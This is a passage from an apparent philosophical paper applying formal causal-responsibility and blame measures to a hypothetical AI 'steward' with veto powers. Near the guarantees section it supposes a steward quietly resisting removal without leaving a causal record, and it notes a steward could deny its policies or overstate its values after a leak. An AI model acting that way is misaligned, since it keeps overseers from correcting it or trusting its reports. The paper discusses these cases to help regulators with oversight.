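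For the approved plant, four agents remain, and the order in which they act can determine whether the steward is responsible for not seeking a veto. Suppose the three panel members decide in turn and the steward acts last. If the first two consent and the third refuses, the third is second-order responsible, because if she had consented, the steward could have stopped the plant and would have been responsible for it. If the first member refuses, she is fourth-order responsible by the same reasoning. The steward is not responsible at any order unless all three consent. But if the steward has to request a veto before the panel can consider it, and makes no request, then the steward is the one who is fourth-order responsible.

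### What the steward cannot do and what it should not do

The figure of 1/4 assumes that the panel's consent does not depend on the steward. If the members would agree to any veto the steward asked for, each Cᵢ has the equation Cᵢ = V, where V = 1 now includes asking. Setting V to 1 then makes all three consent, so the veto works and the plant fails with no further change. So k is 0, and the steward's degree of responsibility returns to 1 because it can get the panel's consent by asking.

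The steward's degree of responsibility can also be 0. Halpern lets the modeller treat some facts as background by making them exogenous, so they cannot be causes and contingencies cannot change them. If the panel's refusal is background, the steward's veto could never have worked, and its inaction is not a cause. The steward's degree is 0, 1/4 or 1, depending on whether the model treats consent as fixed, as the panel's own choice, or as something the steward controls. To choose among these models, a regulator would need evidence about how the panel responds to requests.

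Counterfactual responsibility handles persuasion less well, because it requires a strategy that works whatever the other agents do. If the steward could persuade each member 99 times out of 100, independently of the others, it would get all three consents about 97% of the time. But as long as the members remain free to refuse, it has no guaranteed strategy and so is not responsible. Replacing the members with the equation Cᵢ = V makes the steward responsible, but only by treating them as mechanisms it controls.

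A charter might instead forbid the steward to veto without the panel's consent but leave it able to do so. The equation is then still P = M × (1 − V), and the steward's plain degree of responsibility, which ignores the charter, is 1. But under Halpern and Hitchcock's normality ordering, we cannot use a forbidden veto to show that the steward's inaction was a cause. If the steward could have obtained the members' consent only by deceiving or threatening them, which the charter also forbids, its degree is 0. If an honest request would have been enough, the steward had a permitted way to stop the plant, and its degree is 1 even when we take the charter into account.

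Modeling the rule in the equation as a physical limit would give 1/4, which is wrong in either case. It would also remove the plain but-for finding, which can reveal mistakes in the charter.

Naumov and Tao's example of launching American nuclear missiles shows how physical design can limit an agent's ability to act alone. After the president authorizes a launch, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the keys are 12 feet apart so that one person cannot turn both. An order forbidding an officer to turn both keys would have left the officer able to do it. The distance would not stop a steward that can operate machines at both keys.

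## A steward that would have stepped in anyway: responsibility for guaranteed outcomes

The chemical plant was built because the steward did not use its veto. A steward may also leave a power unused because people have already done what it wanted. Suppose two cities share a reservoir that a drought will empty by August unless they ration water. They negotiate quotas and keep to them, and the reservoir lasts the summer. If they had not agreed by the first of June, the steward would have closed the valves under a standing policy.

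Four variables describe the case:

- A = 1 if the cities agree to ration
- P = 1 if the steward's policy, its backstop, is in force
- S = 1 if the steward closes the valves
- O = 1 if the reservoir lasts the summer

The equations are

S = P × (1 − A) and O = max(A, S).

The steward acts only if the policy is in force and the cities fail to agree, and the reservoir lasts if either the cities agree or the steward acts. In fact, the policy was in force (P = 1) and the cities agreed (A = 1), so the steward did not act (S = 0) and the reservoir lasted (O = 1). If the cities had failed to agree, the steward would have acted (S = 1) and the reservoir would still have lasted (O = 1).

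### The controller who never has to act

Philosophers have argued about this structure since Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate possibilities and moral responsibility*, attacked the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. In his story, which *Frankfurt-Style Cases and the Significance of the First Impression* (2009) retells, a man named Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal this. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and will step in only if Jones is going to decide against the action. Jones decides on his own to perform it, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided the act, yet Frankfurt thinks Jones is as responsible as he would have been without Black. In Frankfurt's view, conditions can be sufficient for an act without bringing it about.

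Let A = 1 if Jones decides on his own, P = 1 if Black is ready, S = 1 if Black intervenes and O = 1 if Jones performs the act. The equations and the actual values are then the same as in the reservoir example. But Black guarantees Jones's own act, whereas the steward guarantees only that there will be water.

This difference matters for a common reply to Frankfurt, set out in *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*. Black has to wait for some sign of what Jones will decide, such as a moment of hesitation, and the sign is up to Jones. Jones therefore keeps a thin alternative, and the principle may survive. The cities had a much more substantial alternative, since they could have let the first of June pass without agreeing and the steward would not have interfered with that choice. So even people who accept *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, which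 holds that Frankfurt's stories should not change our minds about the principle, can hold the cities responsible for agreeing. It is harder to say whether the cities are responsible for the reservoir's lasting, since they could not have let it run dry.

A steward could also act more like Black, watching the negotiations and persuading the delegates to agree at the first sign of deadlock. The agreement would then be certain, and the delegates' only alternative, a slight one, would be to show that sign. A steward that wants to leave people a real choice should therefore wait until they have chosen before it steps in.

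### What the agreement caused

The agreement is not a but-for cause of the reservoir lasting, because the steward would have saved the water without it, but it is a Halpern–Pearl cause. Under the modified definition, we hold S at its actual value of 0 and set A to 0, which gives O = max(0, 0) = 0. In this scenario, the cities fail to agree and the steward leaves the valves open even though its policy is in force. The original definition also allows us to hold S at 0. Since that doesn't change S from its actual value, k is 0 and the agreement's degree of responsibility is 1.

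One may object that in this contingency the steward breaks its own policy. Chockler and Halpern let the modeller rule out contingencies that contradict the story, which is how Suzy's degree could fall to 1/2. If we rule this one out, the nearest remaining contingency is that somebody has switched the backstop off (P = 0). The reservoir then lasts if the cities agree and runs dry if they don't. One variable has changed, so k is 1 and the degree is 1/2. Suppose, however, that the charter entrenches the policy so firmly that we must rule out this contingency too. Then no contingency is left, so the agreement is not a cause and its degree is 0.

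The cities do the same thing in all three calculations, but their degree of responsibility changes with the steward's reliability. If the steward fails to respond once in a million summers, we can reasonably imagine that failure, and the cities' degree is 1. If it cannot fail, their degree is at most 1/2. A normality ordering also reduces the cities' causal credit when the charter requires both the policy and the response, because every witness world then contains a breach and none is as normal as what happened.

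The same reasoning gives the right answer about a railway, so this may not be a simple mistake in the method. In another of Ned Hall's stories, an engineer flips a switch and sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks meet again further on, so the train arrives either way. Halpern finds that, with one variable for each track, flipping the switch is a cause of the arrival under all three versions of the definition. If we hold "the train took the left track" at its actual value of 0 and undo the flip, the train never arrives. Few people would say that the engineer caused the train to arrive, and Halpern avoids that verdict by appealing to normality, since it is abnormal for a train not to follow the switch.

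If we fix P at 1, the reservoir's equations become S = 1 − A and O = max(A, S). The railway's equations are the same except for one extra variable between the switch and the arrival. Anyone who wants to credit the cities but not the engineer therefore has to rely on a difference that these equations leave out. The relevant difference seems to me to be that the engineer only redirected a train that was already coming, while the cities themselves used less water.

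### Whether the idle policy caused anything

The steward's policy ensured that the reservoir would last. Even so, it is not a Halpern–Pearl cause under any version of the definition.

- Under the modified version, we set P to 0. The cities still agree, so O is still 1 whichever other variables we freeze. The policy is not part of a larger cause either, because the agreement is already a cause by itself and AC3 excludes any set that contains it and something more.
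- Under the original version, we may suppose that the cities fail to agree. O then depends on P, so AC2(a) holds. But AC2(b) requires the reservoir to last when the policy is in force and S returns to its actual value of 0, and max(0, 0) is 0. Putting S in W and fixing its value does not help, because P affects O only through S.
- The updated version asks for more than the original, so it excludes the policy too.

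The policy's degree of responsibility is therefore 0. Halpern gets the same result for a forest fire, where lightning corresponds to the agreement and an arsonist's match to the policy. Once he adds a variable for "the match fell and there was no lightning", which corresponds to S, the match is not even part of a cause.

The verdict depends heavily on the extra variable S. If we leave S out and write O = max(A, P), the outcome stays the same for every combination of A and P. But under the original definition, the agreement and the policy are now both causes, each with degree of responsibility 1/2, like the two throws in the bottle model without the hits.

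We could instead add a different variable, Q = A × (1 − P), for "the cities agree and there is no backstop", and write O = max(P, Q). The outcomes are again the same. But if we hold Q at its actual value of 0 and remove the policy, O becomes 0. The policy is now a cause with degree 1, and the agreement is not part of any cause. A steward that supplied this model would take all the credit from the cities.

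A practical reason to choose S over Q is that an inspector can check whether the valves moved, and a saboteur could jam them without changing the policy or the agreement. Q does not correspond to any separate event and only repeats information already in A and P. A regulator could therefore insist that every model include a variable for what the steward actually did.

The steward's degree of responsibility of 0 also depends on allowing the situation in which the cities fail and the steward does not respond, which the objection about broken policies would rule out. If we rule it out under the modified definition, the agreement is no longer a cause by itself. The agreement and the policy are a cause together, because removing both empties the reservoir, and each is part of that cause. So anyone who reduces the cities' responsibility because the steward never fails should accept that the steward's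 policy is part of the cause.

### Sufficient by law or by a process

Whether the policy passes the NESS test depends on what "sufficient" means. If it means that the laws of the model guarantee the result, P = 1 is sufficient for O = 1, because the reservoir lasts whether or not the cities agree. Removing P = 1 from the sufficient set leaves nothing that ensures O = 1, so on this reading the policy is a NESS cause, even though no process ran from it to the reservoir.

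Fumerton and Kress call this lawful sufficiency. X is lawfully sufficient for Y if X and the laws of nature together entail Y, though neither does so alone. The relation need not run from cause to effect, so a rapid fall in a barometer may, in the right conditions, be lawfully sufficient for a storm without causing it. Causal sufficiency is narrower because it requires a causal succession from X to Y.

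In Fumerton and Kress's main example, a ship cannot reach port because a bridge has collapsed and blocked the river. A second bridge further upstream has also collapsed, and would have stopped the ship if it had got that far. Wright argues that the second collapse was not a NESS cause of the delay, because the ship never reached it. Fumerton and Kress reply that the second blockage, the ship's position below it and the lack of another route already entail that the ship will not arrive, so the second collapse is a necessary element of a lawfully sufficient set. The steward's policy is like the second collapse, because it would have produced the outcome if the actual cause had not.

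Requiring lawful sufficiency can also mean that people don't get credit they deserve. Fumerton and Kress imagine a bomb that goes off when a radioactive atom decays, which might take minutes or thousands of years. It destroys a house after five minutes, ten minutes before a neighbour's ordinary bomb would have done so. Planting the first bomb was not lawfully sufficient for the explosion, and the house would have been destroyed anyway, so the first bomb fails both the NESS test and the but-for test. Suppose a campaigner's speeches persuaded the cities to ration, but could easily have failed to. If their success was truly a matter of chance, the idle policy counts as a cause under the lawful reading, but her speeches do not. A causal model can avoid this by including the outcome of the chance event in the context, which makes her speeches a Halpern–Pearl cause.

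The obvious repair is to require causal sufficiency, but Fumerton and Kress warn that this comes close to defining causation in terms of causation. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) quotes Wright's answer, which relies on causal laws. When every condition in the "if" part of a causal law holds, the "then" part follows immediately, and the relation holds only in that direction. Conditions are causally sufficient for a result if they make up the whole "if" part of such a law.

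Three causal laws govern the reservoir. If the cities ration, the water lasts. If the steward closes the valves, the water lasts. If the policy is in force and the cities do not agree, the steward closes the valves. The policy appears only in the third law, which did not apply because the cities agreed. On Wright's account, the policy therefore caused nothing.

This only partly answers the charge of circularity. "Whenever the policy is in force, the reservoir lasts" is also true and general, and we must already know something about causes to see that it is not a causal law. This is a serious problem for a philosopher who wants to define causation without using the concept, but it is less serious for a regulator, because the engineers who installed the valves can say which mechanisms exist before anybody asks what caused a particular result. Wright contrasts his reliance on laws with Moore's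 view that we simply recognize causation when we see it, which Wright thinks depends too much on Moore's own intuition. Relying on intuition would also be a problem for two inspectors whose intuitions about the reservoir differed.

### Beckers's counterfactual NESS definition

Beckers turns Wright's idea into a formal test by treating each structural equation as a summary of causal laws. The test has three steps.

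- Some facts are sufficient for E = e if the equation for E gives e whatever values the other variables take.
- C = c directly NESS-causes E = e if it belongs to a set of actual facts that is sufficient for E = e, and the rest of the set is not.
- C = c NESS-causes E = e if a chain of direct NESS causes leads from one to the other.

The agreement passes the test because A = 1 makes O = 1 whatever the value of S. The equation for O does not include P, so the policy could be a cause only through S. The policy is not a cause in this way, because the cities' agreement alone makes S = 0, and S = 0 does not help the reservoir last.

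Counterfactual NESS, or CNESS, adds a condition about making a difference. Suppose C = c NESS-causes E = e along a path p, the list of variables in between. C = c then counts as a cause only if some other value c′ would not have NESS-caused E = e along p or along any path made up only of variables in p. The agreement saved the reservoir directly, so its path is empty. If the cities had not agreed, their failure would have saved the reservoir through S, which is not on that path. The agreement therefore made a difference to how the reservoir was saved and counts as a cause. The policy does not count because it is not a NESS cause.

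An earlier definition by Beckers and Joost Vennekens would have denied the cities credit. It required that c′ not NESS-cause the outcome by any path, but the cities' failure would have NESS-caused it through the steward. Beckers illustrates the problem with a trainee assassin who shoots a victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. Under the earlier definition, the trainee's shot does not count as a cause of the death. Beckers introduced CNESS partly to correct this.

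CNESS also gives a better answer when the steward has to act. Suppose the cities fail to agree on rationing and the steward closes the valves. Their failure NESS-causes the steward's action, which NESS-causes the reservoir's survival, so the plain NESS definition counts their failure as a cause of that survival. CNESS excludes it, because agreeing would have produced the same result by a more direct path.

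| Test | Agreement | Policy | Policy, if the model omits S |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | no | no | no |
| Halpern–Pearl, original | yes | no | yes |
| Halpern–Pearl, modified | yes | no | part of a cause |
| NESS, lawful sufficiency | yes | yes | yes |
| NESS, Beckers's version | yes | no | yes |
| Beckers and Vennekens | no | no | yes |
| CNESS | yes | no | yes |

In the shorter model, the equation for O includes P, so Beckers's definitions treat the policy as directly sufficient. The result still depends on the choice of variables, even when sufficiency is defined more exactly. CNESS also counts the engineer's flip as a cause of the train's arrival when each track has its own variable, so it does not distinguish her from the cities either. NESS can be formalized in other ways. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) combines several formal notions of causal sufficiency with two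 interpretations of necessity to produce twelve definitions.

### When people know about the backstop

So far, the cities' decision has not depended on the policy. In practice, the cities would probably know about the policy, and knowing might change what they do.

They might agree because they would rather choose their own quotas than have the steward close the valves. If they would have kept arguing without that threat, the equation for their decision is A = P. Setting P to 0 then gives A = 0, S = 0 and O = 0. The policy is a but-for cause of the reservoir lasting, with degree of responsibility 1, although the steward never touched a valve. A regulator should therefore find out who knew about a power, and whether they acted on that knowledge, before treating the power as idle.

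The policy might instead make the cities complacent. Suppose they ration only when the policy is absent, so that A = 1 − P. The steward saves the water under the policy, but the cities would have saved it themselves without the policy, so the policy is not a but-for cause. Yet if we hold the cities' inaction fixed and remove the policy, the reservoir runs dry. The policy is therefore a Halpern–Pearl cause with degree of responsibility 1.

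Halpern discusses a case of this form, a variant of the bodyguard's antidote in which the assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. Under all three versions of the definition, the antidote caused the man to survive. Halpern finds this unreasonable, since the bodyguard only neutralized a danger he had created. He uses normality to exclude the verdict, because the assassin in the witness world poisons the coffee without the antidote, which contradicts the story. The steward's case has the same problem, because the complacent city in its witness world neglects the water supply even without a backstop. By this reasoning, the steward should get no credit for a rescue that was needed only because people relied on it.

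### Credit under a perfect backstop

If the policy was not the cities' reason for acting, I think they deserve credit for rationing. They did all the work, and their agreement was a cause under both tests designed for backup cases, Halpern–Pearl and CNESS. The lower degrees of responsibility, 1/2 and 0, depend on how reliable the steward was, which has little to do with how well the cities behaved.

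We can support this by describing the outcome more fully. Fumerton and Kress consider a similar move on behalf of the but-for test. A man who is shot and poisoned at the same moment would still have died without the bullet, but not in the same way. They reject the move as a general method, because if we describe the death in every detail, even the gravitational pull of a passing pedestrian becomes a cause. Here we need to add only one detail, that *the cities themselves* saved the reservoir. The cities' agreement is a but-for cause of that fact. No backstop could have guaranteed it, because if the steward had closed the valves, the steward would have saved the reservoir instead.

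A perfect backstop does make the cities' decision much less important. If they had failed to ration, the steward would have closed the valves, whereas without the steward both cities would have run out of water. The cities controlled whether they rationed but not whether the reservoir lasted. *Responsibility and Control* (1982) argues that even those who think determinism rules out responsibility can agree with Frankfurt that responsibility need not require control. On that view, lacking control over the final result does not by itself deprive the cities of credit.

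Backstops that make a civilization safer also make its own choices less critical, and engineers would regard that loss of importance as a success. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the degree of responsibility to measure fault tolerance, since a robust system doesn't depend entirely on any one component. If the only changes we may imagine are switching backstops off, one backstop lowers the cities' degree of responsibility from 1 to 1/2, and three independent ones lower it to 1/4. But if a single policy controls all three, one change switches them all off, so the degree is 1/2.

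### Power that leaves no causal record

The steward's power over the reservoir was real even though its policy caused nothing. Counterfactual responsibility does not capture it either, because with only these choices open to them, neither the steward nor the cities could have ensured that the reservoir ran dry. A regulator therefore needs another measure. A simple one is to say that a policy P = 1 guarantees an outcome O if

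- [P ← 1, A ← a] O = 1 for every choice a that the people could make, and
- [P ← 0, A ← a] O = 0 for at least one such choice.

The second condition excludes results that would have happened anyway. The agreement passes the same test with A and P swapped, so the cities guaranteed and caused the outcome, while the steward only guaranteed it.

This measure has two advantages for a steward. It distinguishes between events, because a steward that could have prevented almost anything may still have a policy of ensuring only a few things. The steward could have stopped Maite from getting coffee, but it had no plan to ensure that she got it. The steward can also apply the measure before it knows what people will do. Its causal responsibility for the reservoir will be 0 if the cities agree and 1 if they don't, but the guarantee holds either way.

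Suppose the steward applies the same policy to a hundred reservoirs, and at ninety of them the people agree to ration without its influence. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition and CNESS, the policy caused ten reservoirs to last, although it guaranteed that all hundred would. If each group had a 90% chance of agreeing unaided, the policy raised each reservoir's chance of lasting from 0.9 to 1, so one could also grade the guarantee by that increase of 0.1.

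Guarantees are harder to verify than interventions. Closing a valve leaves a record, but a policy of closing it if necessary may not, and the steward might deny having such a policy. The regulator would have to inspect the steward's instructions or test it in simulated droughts.

The difficulty is most serious when the guaranteed outcome is that the steward stays in power. Let O = 1 if the steward stays in power, A = 1 if people choose to keep it, and S = 1 if it blocks an attempt to remove it. The equations are the same as for the reservoir. As long as people are content and do not know that the steward would resist removal, its policy of resisting has a degree of responsibility of 0 for the fact that it stays in power.

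## A laboratory the steward did not inspect: knowledge, cost and blame

An air filter fails at a laboratory that studies a dangerous virus, and the virus escapes and kills people. The steward could have closed the laboratory for repairs a week earlier, but it had never inspected it and thought a leak very unlikely. Let H = 1 if the filter is about to fail, V = 1 if the steward closes the laboratory in time, and D = 1 if the virus escapes. As in the warehouse case, D = H × (1 − V), so the steward's degree of responsibility is 1. It would also be 1 if the steward had known about the filter for a year and done nothing, though most people would judge that steward much more harshly.

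### Blame as expected responsibility

Chockler and Halpern bring in knowledge through the degree of blame. An agent can be unsure of the facts, like a doctor who doesn't know whether a patient has high blood pressure. It can also be unsure how the world works, like a doctor who doesn't know a drug's side effects. The first kind of doubt is about the context u and the second about the model M, so an agent's beliefs are a set K of pairs (M, u), with a probability Pr(M, u) for each pair. The degree of blame for setting X to x, with respect to an outcome φ, is

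Σ Pr(M, u) × dr(M, u),

summed over the pairs in K. Here dr(M, u) is the degree of responsibility that X = x would have for φ in that model and context, once the agent had acted. Blame is thus the degree of responsibility that the agent, given those beliefs, should expect its act to have.

In their main example, ten excellent marksmen fire at a prisoner, who dies. Only one rifle holds live bullets, and none of the marksmen knows which. The man with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 for the death, and the other nine have 0. But each man considers ten situations possible, one for each rifle that could hold the live bullets, and gives each a probability of 1/10. His shot kills the prisoner in only one of them, so every man's degree of blame, including that of the man who killed the prisoner, is 1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0 = 1/10. If that man had been wrongly certain that his rifle held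 blanks, his blame would have been 0 and his responsibility still 1.

The steward thinks there is a 2% chance that the laboratory's filter is about to fail. If it leaves the laboratory open, its degree of responsibility for a leak is 1 when the filter is about to fail and 0 when it isn't, since nothing then escapes. Its degree of blame is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02. If it left fifty such laboratories open, about one would leak, but its degree of blame would be 0.02 for each of them, including the one that leaked.

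The calculation uses only beliefs held before the act, so a steward can do it in advance. It also distinguishes between events that the degree of responsibility treated alike. If the steward believed that holding a traffic light on red had a one-in-a-million chance of saving a cyclist from a fall, its blame for the fall is one in a million. If it watched through a building's cameras as a family burned to death, its blame for those deaths is close to 1.

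An inspection would have changed the steward's degree of blame for leaving the laboratory open. Suppose twenty of every thousand laboratories like this one have a filter about to fail. An inspector would find a warning sign in eighteen of those twenty and in two of the 980 sound ones. Twenty laboratories would then have the sign, and eighteen of them would leak, so a laboratory with the sign has a 0.9 chance of leaking. This one had the sign, so the steward's blame, judged by the beliefs an inspection would have produced, is 0.9.

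### Three sets of beliefs

Chockler and Halpern distinguish what an agent believed before acting, what it should have believed then, and what it believes afterwards. Citing Hart and Honoré, they note that different legal theories have treated each as relevant. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) describes a similar choice for AI agents, between a model of attribution that requires "actual knowledge" of the particular facts and one that expects the agent to avoid reasonably foreseeable consequences.

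Using the beliefs the steward actually held gives a degree of blame of 0.02, but by this measure a steward could keep its blame low by switching off its sensors. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), which concerns companies that rely on AI, distinguishes several ways a company can come to be ignorant. A wilfully blind company deliberately avoids a process that would reveal the truth. A reckless one goes ahead with a process it knows is unreliable, and a negligent one never builds the systems that would have exposed the flaws. A steward that gave the leak a 2% chance might fit any of these descriptions, or might have been careful and unlucky, but its degree of blame based on the beliefs it held is 0.02 in every case.

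Blame tends to be higher when it is judged by beliefs held after the event. Chockler and Halpern adapt an example from Glenn Shafer in which Joe sprays his cornfield with insecticide, which raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. Before anyone falls ill, the chance that the spray will make the difference is 0.1. Once the neighbour has a cold, he must belong to the 30%, two-thirds of whom would have caught it anyway, so Joe's blame rises to 1/3. If a cold costs $300, Joe's bill rises from $30 to $100. In the laboratory case, H = 1 is certain once investigators trace the virus to the filter, and the steward's blame is 1. Such hindsight makes blame equal to responsibility again, so the steward is again to blame for almost everything.

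Judging blame by the beliefs the agent should have held looks like the natural compromise. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's side effects has a degree of blame of 0 relative to his own beliefs. A lawyer could reply that the side effects are well documented, and that the doctor should have read about them and taken the patient's blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is high relative to the beliefs he would then have had.

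The three sets of beliefs coincide if the steward knows everything. K then contains only the actual situation, with probability 1, and the sum has a single term:

degree of blame = 1 × degree of responsibility.

An omniscient steward cannot use ignorance as an excuse, so its degree of blame is 1 for each of the thousand fires and also for Maite's coffee. A real steward would know less, but if it is 99% sure that an event will happen unless it steps in, its blame for letting the event happen is already 0.99. The degree of blame therefore distinguishes less and less between events as the steward's knowledge grows.

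### What an agent that can look anywhere should have known

A doctor's duty to find things out has fairly clear limits. He should read the warnings and do the usual tests, but nobody expects him to follow his patients home. A steward could read every technician's messages and put a camera beside every filter. If it should have known whatever it could have found out, it should have known nearly everything, and its blame again equals its responsibility.

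Someone therefore has to decide how far the steward may look. If it has no access to the laboratory, the beliefs it should have had are the ones it did have, and its blame is 0.02. If it may also consult public maintenance records, which show that the filter is overdue for replacement, the chance of a leak rises to 0.1. If it has a right to inspect the laboratory, the figure is 0.9. The steward behaves the same way in all three cases, and only the privacy rules differ.

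Ordinary judgments of blame have a similar structure, according to the psychologist Bertram Malle and his colleagues. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarizes their account as saying that blame for unintended harm depends on whether the agent had an obligation to prevent the outcome and the capacity to do so. Most people escape blame for a great many harms because they lacked the capacity to prevent them. A steward nearly always has that capacity, so its blame depends almost entirely on whether it had an obligation.

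A modest obligation would be to heed any warning that arrives. *Ignorance as an excuse, formally* (2025) uses the example of a father who gives his daughter a poisoned chocolate bar. If he has no idea that it might be poisoned, his ignorance fully excuses him. If the news has warned of poisoned chocolate, and the warning contradicts nothing he knows to be true, he has no reason to disbelieve it and is no longer excused. Similarly, a steward that had received a technician's complaint about the filter could not plead ignorance. This rule requires no new surveillance, but it doesn't protect against harm where technicians are afraid to complain.

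An agent may also know about a danger without knowing how to prevent it. Naumov and Tao describe a game in which Bob must draw one of two straws that Alice has arranged. Drawing one of them would certainly prevent the bad outcome, so by their basic definition Bob is responsible if he draws the other. They call this unacceptable because he can't tell the straws apart, and note that in earlier work an agent is responsible only if they knew which strategy would have worked.

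The degree of blame has the same problem. Suppose the steward knows that exactly one of forty laboratories will leak, has no information about which, and can close only one. It closes number 7, and number 12 leaks. The leak depended on its choice, since closing number 12 would have prevented it. Before choosing, the steward could expect its choice to be a cause of a leak with probability 39/40, so its degree of blame is 0.975 whichever laboratory it closes.

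### Comparing the alternatives

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, avoid this result by comparing what the agent did with what else it could have done. For an act a and an alternative a′, let

δ = max(0, Pr(φ if the agent does a) − Pr(φ if the agent does a′)).

Whichever of the forty laboratories the steward closes, the chance of a leak is 39/40, so δ is 0 and the steward is not blameworthy for closing number 7.

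Cost also enters. Bob could have saved Tom by giving up his own life, and did nothing. The difference in Tom's chance of dying is 1, but few people would blame Bob. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore discount for cost, in the way that Friedenberg and Halpern later extended to groups. The blameworthiness of a for φ, relative to a′, is

δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0))/N,

where c is the expected cost of an act and N is a number larger than the cost of any available act. The larger N is, the less cost matters. An act's overall blameworthiness is the highest figure that any alternative gives.

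Given the beliefs that an inspection would have produced, the probability of a leak is 0.9 if the steward leaves the laboratory open and 0 if it closes it, so δ = 0.9. Let N be 100, and let the effort of inspecting and closing the laboratory have a cost of 1. The steward's blameworthiness is then 0.9 × 99/100 = 0.891. The discount that excuses Bob barely reduces a steward's blame, because few actions take a steward much effort.

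However, the steward could have had those beliefs only by inspecting, which might have meant watching the staff and reading their messages. If we put the loss of privacy at 60, the extra cost is 61 and the blameworthiness falls to 0.9 × 39/100 = 0.351.

This calculation still assumes that there was a warning sign to find, which the steward could not know before it looked. A fairer test of the decision not to inspect uses the steward's beliefs at the time. Inspecting, and closing the laboratory if the sign was there, would have reduced the chance of a leak from 20 in a thousand to 2 in a thousand, so δ = 0.018. The staff would have lost their privacy whether or not the steward found anything. The test should also include the options of installing a pressure sensor on the filter, which would catch fifteen failures in twenty and record nothing about people, and closing the laboratory without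 looking, which would end valuable research.

| Alternative to doing nothing | δ | Extra cost | Blameworthiness, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect, privacy not counted | 0.018 | 1 | 0.0178 |
| Inspect, privacy priced at 60 | 0.018 | 61 | 0.0070 |
| Fit a pressure sensor | 0.015 | 2 | 0.0147 |
| Close without inspecting | 0.020 | 90 | 0.0020 |

If we take privacy into account, the sensor gives the highest figure, so the steward's blameworthiness is 0.0147. The intrusiveness of an inspection doesn't excuse the steward if a less intrusive precaution was available. These numbers are small because any one laboratory was unlikely to leak. A steward that neglected a thousand such laboratories would have a total blameworthiness of 14.7, nearly the fifteen leaks that sensors could be expected to prevent.

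A steward could make such comparisons before acting. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that the computing time grows only polynomially with the number of situations the agent considers possible and the number of acts available to it, because the agent doesn't have to search through contingencies. A ubiquitous agent would still have to simplify, since both numbers would be enormous.

Good outcomes need separate treatment. If Bob could have shot Tom and did not, Bob's blameworthiness for Tom's being alive is 1, which is the same problem as with Maite's coffee. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer to speak of praiseworthiness here. They compare the act only with a default, typically doing nothing, and require that the agent intended the outcome. A steward that merely leaves Maite alone has followed the default, so it earns no praise. Comparing only with a default would not work for blame, because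 a steward whose default was to do nothing could never be to blame for an omission. The comparison also requires a default, and an agent that is always doing something may not have one.

### Who sets the price of privacy

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure cost by the agent's own utility function, which assigns a number to how good the agent considers each possible outcome. This suits Bob, who would be giving up his own life. In the laboratory, the staff would lose privacy, and a steward that cared nothing for privacy would count that cost as 0. An aligned steward ought to care, since the people it serves do. But then its blame depends partly on what it says its values are, and after a leak it would have a reason to say that it had valued privacy very highly.

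The modeller also has a good deal of freedom, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let them partly decide which variables count as costs and expect N to vary with the situation. With the cost of privacy set at 60, raising N from 100 to 1,000 increases the figure for an inspection from 0.0070 to 0.0169, even though the judgements about privacy and leaks stay the same.

The treatment of costs to third parties matters even more in an emergency. Suppose a steward with one crew sends it to the family at number 417, and the garden shed burns. Sending the crew to the shed would have saved it with the same effort, so if effort is the only cost counted, the steward's blameworthiness for the shed is 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept the equivalent result for a runaway trolley, where someone who diverts it from five people onto one is fully blameworthy for the one death. They use intention to distinguish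 that person from a murderer. If we instead count the family's deaths as a cost of saving the shed, and set that cost at 99, the steward's blameworthiness drops to 0.01. This is close to Singer's condition about comparable moral importance, but with a numerical comparison.

It seems best for somebody other than the steward to decide, before anything leaks, how much privacy should count against inspecting a place. The laboratory's staff and the people who live downwind would probably choose different weights, so a legislature is a more plausible judge than either group. It could give privacy some weight in a laboratory and much more in a bedroom. A regulator could then check the steward's excuses against its past conduct. If the steward had read technicians' messages the month before to save a little electricity, it could hardly claim that privacy had kept it from looking for a deadly leak.

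Because N is larger than any cost, the discount never reduces blameworthiness to zero, so a high cost can't represent an outright ban. If the law forbids the steward to read private messages at all, it is better to leave that act off the list of alternatives and compare what the steward did with what it was allowed to do.

### Causing an outcome and expecting it

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives a degree of blameworthiness of 0 whenever the agent is certain that its act makes no difference to the outcome. In their version of Frankfurt's story, Jones poisons Smith, but if he hadn't, Black would have made him shoot Smith. If Jones was certain of this, his blameworthiness for the death is 0, even though he meant to kill Smith. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this result reasonable and add that nobody could really be so certain.

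Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, disagrees. If ten members of a firing squad all have live bullets and each is sure that the others will fire, nobody changes the probability of the death, so nobody is responsible. He calls this unacceptable and proposes a definition that combines causation with belief. An agent that does a is responsible for an outcome O if

- a caused O, by the CNESS definition used for the reservoir, and
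- there was an alternative a′ such that, on the agent's beliefs, either O was less likely under a′, or O was equally likely but the agent was less likely to be a cause of it.

Beckers also requires that the agent had control over its act. He considers an AI system to have control over any act that results from the correct operation of its program.

The order of priority within the belief condition is important. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proposed that an agent should minimize the probability of *causing* the outcome. Beckers replies with an example in which a bomb is wired to two switches. An assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that his colleague will turn the first switch on, which would set the bomb off. If the assassin turns on the second, the bomb is certain to explode, but his choice will be a cause only if the first switch is off, a 40% chance. If he leaves it off, the bomb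 is less likely to explode, but his choice has a 60% chance of being a cause of the explosion, because one of the detonators works only when the second switch is off. An agent that cared only about not being a cause would therefore turn the second switch on. A steward trained to avoid being a cause might make the same mistake, and Beckers's definition would not excuse it.

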